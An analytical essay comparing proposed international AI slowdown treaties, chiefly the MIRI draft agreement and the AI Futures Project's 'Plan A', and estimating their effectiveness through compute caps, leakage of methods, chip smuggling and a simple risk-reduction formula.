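Earlier arms treaties took between 8 and 22 years to cover what their first limits had left out. The limits in the MIRI agreement could change much faster. Its technical body would test models trained in the permitted range to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve. If the tests showed a security risk, the body's director could immediately change the thresholds for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the Executive Council approved it, and each Council member would have a veto.

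*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same thresholds, but a 15-state council could confirm a change by majority vote. The newer version gives the two strongest powers more reason to join. It also lets either of them block a stricter limit after a month, and the history of SALT I suggests that a country will do this when it benefits from the gap.

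### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a different kind of proposal, a detailed scenario with technical supplements. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecast *AI 2027*. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits it to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI could keep improving in the meantime under joint American and Chinese supervision.

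The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides data centres into two types. Some may only run approved models, while others may also train models and do experiments, which auditors from both governments can observe. Nearly all code and methods would become public, but model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. Outside experts could then check whether a model was safe, and companies would have less reason to race for better methods because rivals could copy them at once. The two governments would agree on which abilities and methods were too dangerous.

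Inside the monitored centres, Plan A depends much less on compute as a proxy than the MIRI agreement does, because examiners can read the code and test the models. Outside them, it depends almost completely on compute, because it makes the methods public and relies on nobody else having enough chips to use them.

The plan's authors know that publication helps secret projects. They estimate that about 67 percent of progress in methods and data would leak under full transparency, compared with 14 percent if researchers lived and worked in sealed sites. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the co-authors, turns this into a share of all progress. It assumes that 10 percent of the value of model weights also leaks, and that half of all progress comes from methods and half from training compute:

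0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.38

With transparency, a secret project could use 38 percent of the progress made in public. With sealed sites, the figure falls to 7 percent, but outsiders learn almost nothing about whether the models are safe. The authors prefer transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

### If frontier models need less compute

After McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN objected on December 5 that this was very bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, and for Plan A in particular. If frontier models take less compute than people had assumed, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train them, or may soon be. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A modelled, so the slowdown could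 not last as long.

The objection is strongest against drafts with a high cap. Some proposals set the limit at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, which would have allowed most of those models. MIRI's cap is 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower than 10^26. If Anthropic's models took close to 10^26 FLOP, developers would need about four years to match them under MIRI's cap if training efficiency tripled each year, or two years if it rose tenfold each year. If some of the models took only 10^25 FLOP, those times would halve. The research ban could lengthen them, but the cap's safety margin would be smaller than its distance from 10^26 suggests.

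The statement matters for Plan A mainly because McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better methods. If methods account for 80 percent of progress instead of half, the share that leaks under full transparency rises from 38 to about 56 percent. Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing research on methods and getting most of its progress from extra compute, but it would start with whatever methods the companies had already found.

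Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a contributor to Plan A, gives the plan's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to gather in secret. With methods ten times as efficient, it would take 0.5 to 1 percent. That would still be an enormous number of devices, so consumer hardware is not the immediate problem.

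Missing AI chips are a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. At 40 percent of rated speed, a site with 5 percent of the median number could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. China's government might know where these chips are and declare them under a treaty. If it didn't declare them, the other parties would have trouble finding them.

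Most of this concerns cheating, so it lowers compliance more than effectiveness. Even when every state complies, falling compute requirements matter because private groups can reach dangerous abilities with chips the treaty leaves unmonitored. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* defends the plan's modelling by arguing that breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. This is reassuring about a sudden leap, but steady efficiency gains of three to ten times a year would eventually let private groups reach the same abilities on unmonitored chips.

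### Putting effectiveness into numbers

A rough formula helps to show how much the gap between compute and danger matters:

effectiveness = s × r − d

Here s is the share of catastrophic risk that comes from systems above the limit, r is the fraction of that share the treaty removes, and d is the risk it adds by pushing developers towards other dangerous activities. Suppose 60 percent of the risk lies above the limit, the treaty removes 80 percent of that, and displacement adds back 5 percent of the original total. Then effectiveness is

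0.6 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.43

If adoption is 0.3 and compliance 0.7, the overall reduction is 0.43 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 9 percent. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent would expect the treaty to lower it to 9.1 percent. None of these inputs has been measured. The results below show the effect of changing s alone, or s and d together.

| Share of risk above the limit (s) | Effectiveness with d = 0.05 | Overall reduction | Effectiveness with d = 0.15 | Overall reduction |
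|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 14.1% | 0.57 | 12.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 9.0% | 0.33 | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 4.0% | 0.09 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.6% | −0.07 | −1.5% |

With the same adoption and compliance, the treaty could remove a seventh of the risk or almost none. It does harm if most of the danger is below the limit and displacement is large.

People will disagree about s partly because they fear different catastrophes. Suppose half the total risk comes from AI escaping human control, 30 percent from biological weapons and 20 percent from cyberattacks. If nine-tenths of the loss-of-control risk lies above the cap but only three-tenths of each of the others, s is 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.06, or 0.6. Someone who accepted those fractions but attributed 20 percent of the total risk to loss of control, 50 percent to biological weapons and 30 percent to cyberattacks would get an s of 0.42 and an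 overall risk reduction of 6 percent.

The value of s also falls during the treaty, as better methods make dangerous abilities possible in models below the cap. A stricter cap raises s at the start, but it also forbids a larger number of harmless models. The research ban slows the fall in s. Rules on post-training and chips mainly reduce d, because they block other uses of the compute that a cap frees.

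### Published estimates

Experts have often published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Estimates of how much a particular treaty would change that probability are much rarer.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the clearest estimates. It puts the chance of a "great future" at 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh compute caps, and 95 percent with a well-executed ten-year Plan A. If every other future counts as a failure, the caps alone cut the chance of failure from 80 to 50 percent, a reduction of about 38 percent, which happens to be close to the 43 percent in the worked example. The well-executed plan cuts it from 80 to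 5 percent, a reduction of about 94 percent.

These are one person's guesses, and that person helped write the plan that scores best. A future can fall short of great without being a catastrophe. The 50 percent is for the crude version, which allows no exceptions for safety research, so it doesn't apply directly to the MIRI agreement, which allows some. The 95 percent depends on the deal holding and officials running it well. The same essay cites an estimated chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. If a breakdown returned the odds to 20 percent, the chance of a great future would be about 58 percent, and the plan would remove a little under half the chance of failure. This calculation leaves out the chance that a secret project would overtake the deal, which the author puts at about 20 percent.

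Kokotajlo, another co-author, is less optimistic and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). They also report that the plan's authors give it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. If the chance of adoption in the worked example is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the overall reduction in risk falls from 9 to 3 percent.

### Buying time and using it

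The formula assumes the treaty removes risk permanently, but a cap mostly postpones risk until efficiency gains offset the cap or the parties end the agreement. The size of r therefore depends on how people use the delay.

Suppose work on safety removes a fraction h of the remaining danger each year, and the delay lasts T years. Then

r = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 10 percent, a 6-year delay removes 47 percent of the danger, and removing 80 percent takes about 15 years. If h is 25 percent, removing 80 percent takes less than 6 years. Safety work won't progress this evenly, but the calculation shows why a short delay with intense research can remove more of the danger than a long delay with little research.

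The Plan A essay makes much the same argument. It predicts a larger gain from turning a crude slowdown into a well-run one than from going from no slowdown to a crude one. Researchers learn most from models similar to those that will later be dangerous, and capable models can help with the work. In a coordinated slowdown, companies can also use safer but less efficient methods, such as training models whose written reasoning people can read. A strict compute cap allows little of this because it keeps every new model weak.

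MIRI's drafters are much more sceptical about using advanced AI to make AI safe. They argue that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to try, and that building more capable ones to help would itself create the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially but prefer an agreement that could last for decades. If they are right, the extra years under a cap are worth more than the Plan A essay implies, though researchers would spend them studying weaker models than the ones they fear. Nobody has tried a slowdown, so neither side has evidence from one.

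Time can also add risk. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that companies and countries would accumulate chips and know of forbidden methods throughout the slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, a project that used them all at once might reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of this could tempt others to go first. In the formula, this risk would increase d every year the treaty lasted. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical review, doubts that a faster takeoff has to be more dangerous, because researchers would by then know more about making AI safe.

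*Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, proposes building new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each side's chips would be close to the other's territory and hard to defend, so the owner would be likely to destroy them if the deal failed. A simpler remedy is to have fewer chips. *Plan A* also mentions a version that would be easier to enforce, which slows AI mainly by limiting compute instead of methods. This version would leave less hardware for a defector to use, but it would rely more heavily on compute as a measure of danger.
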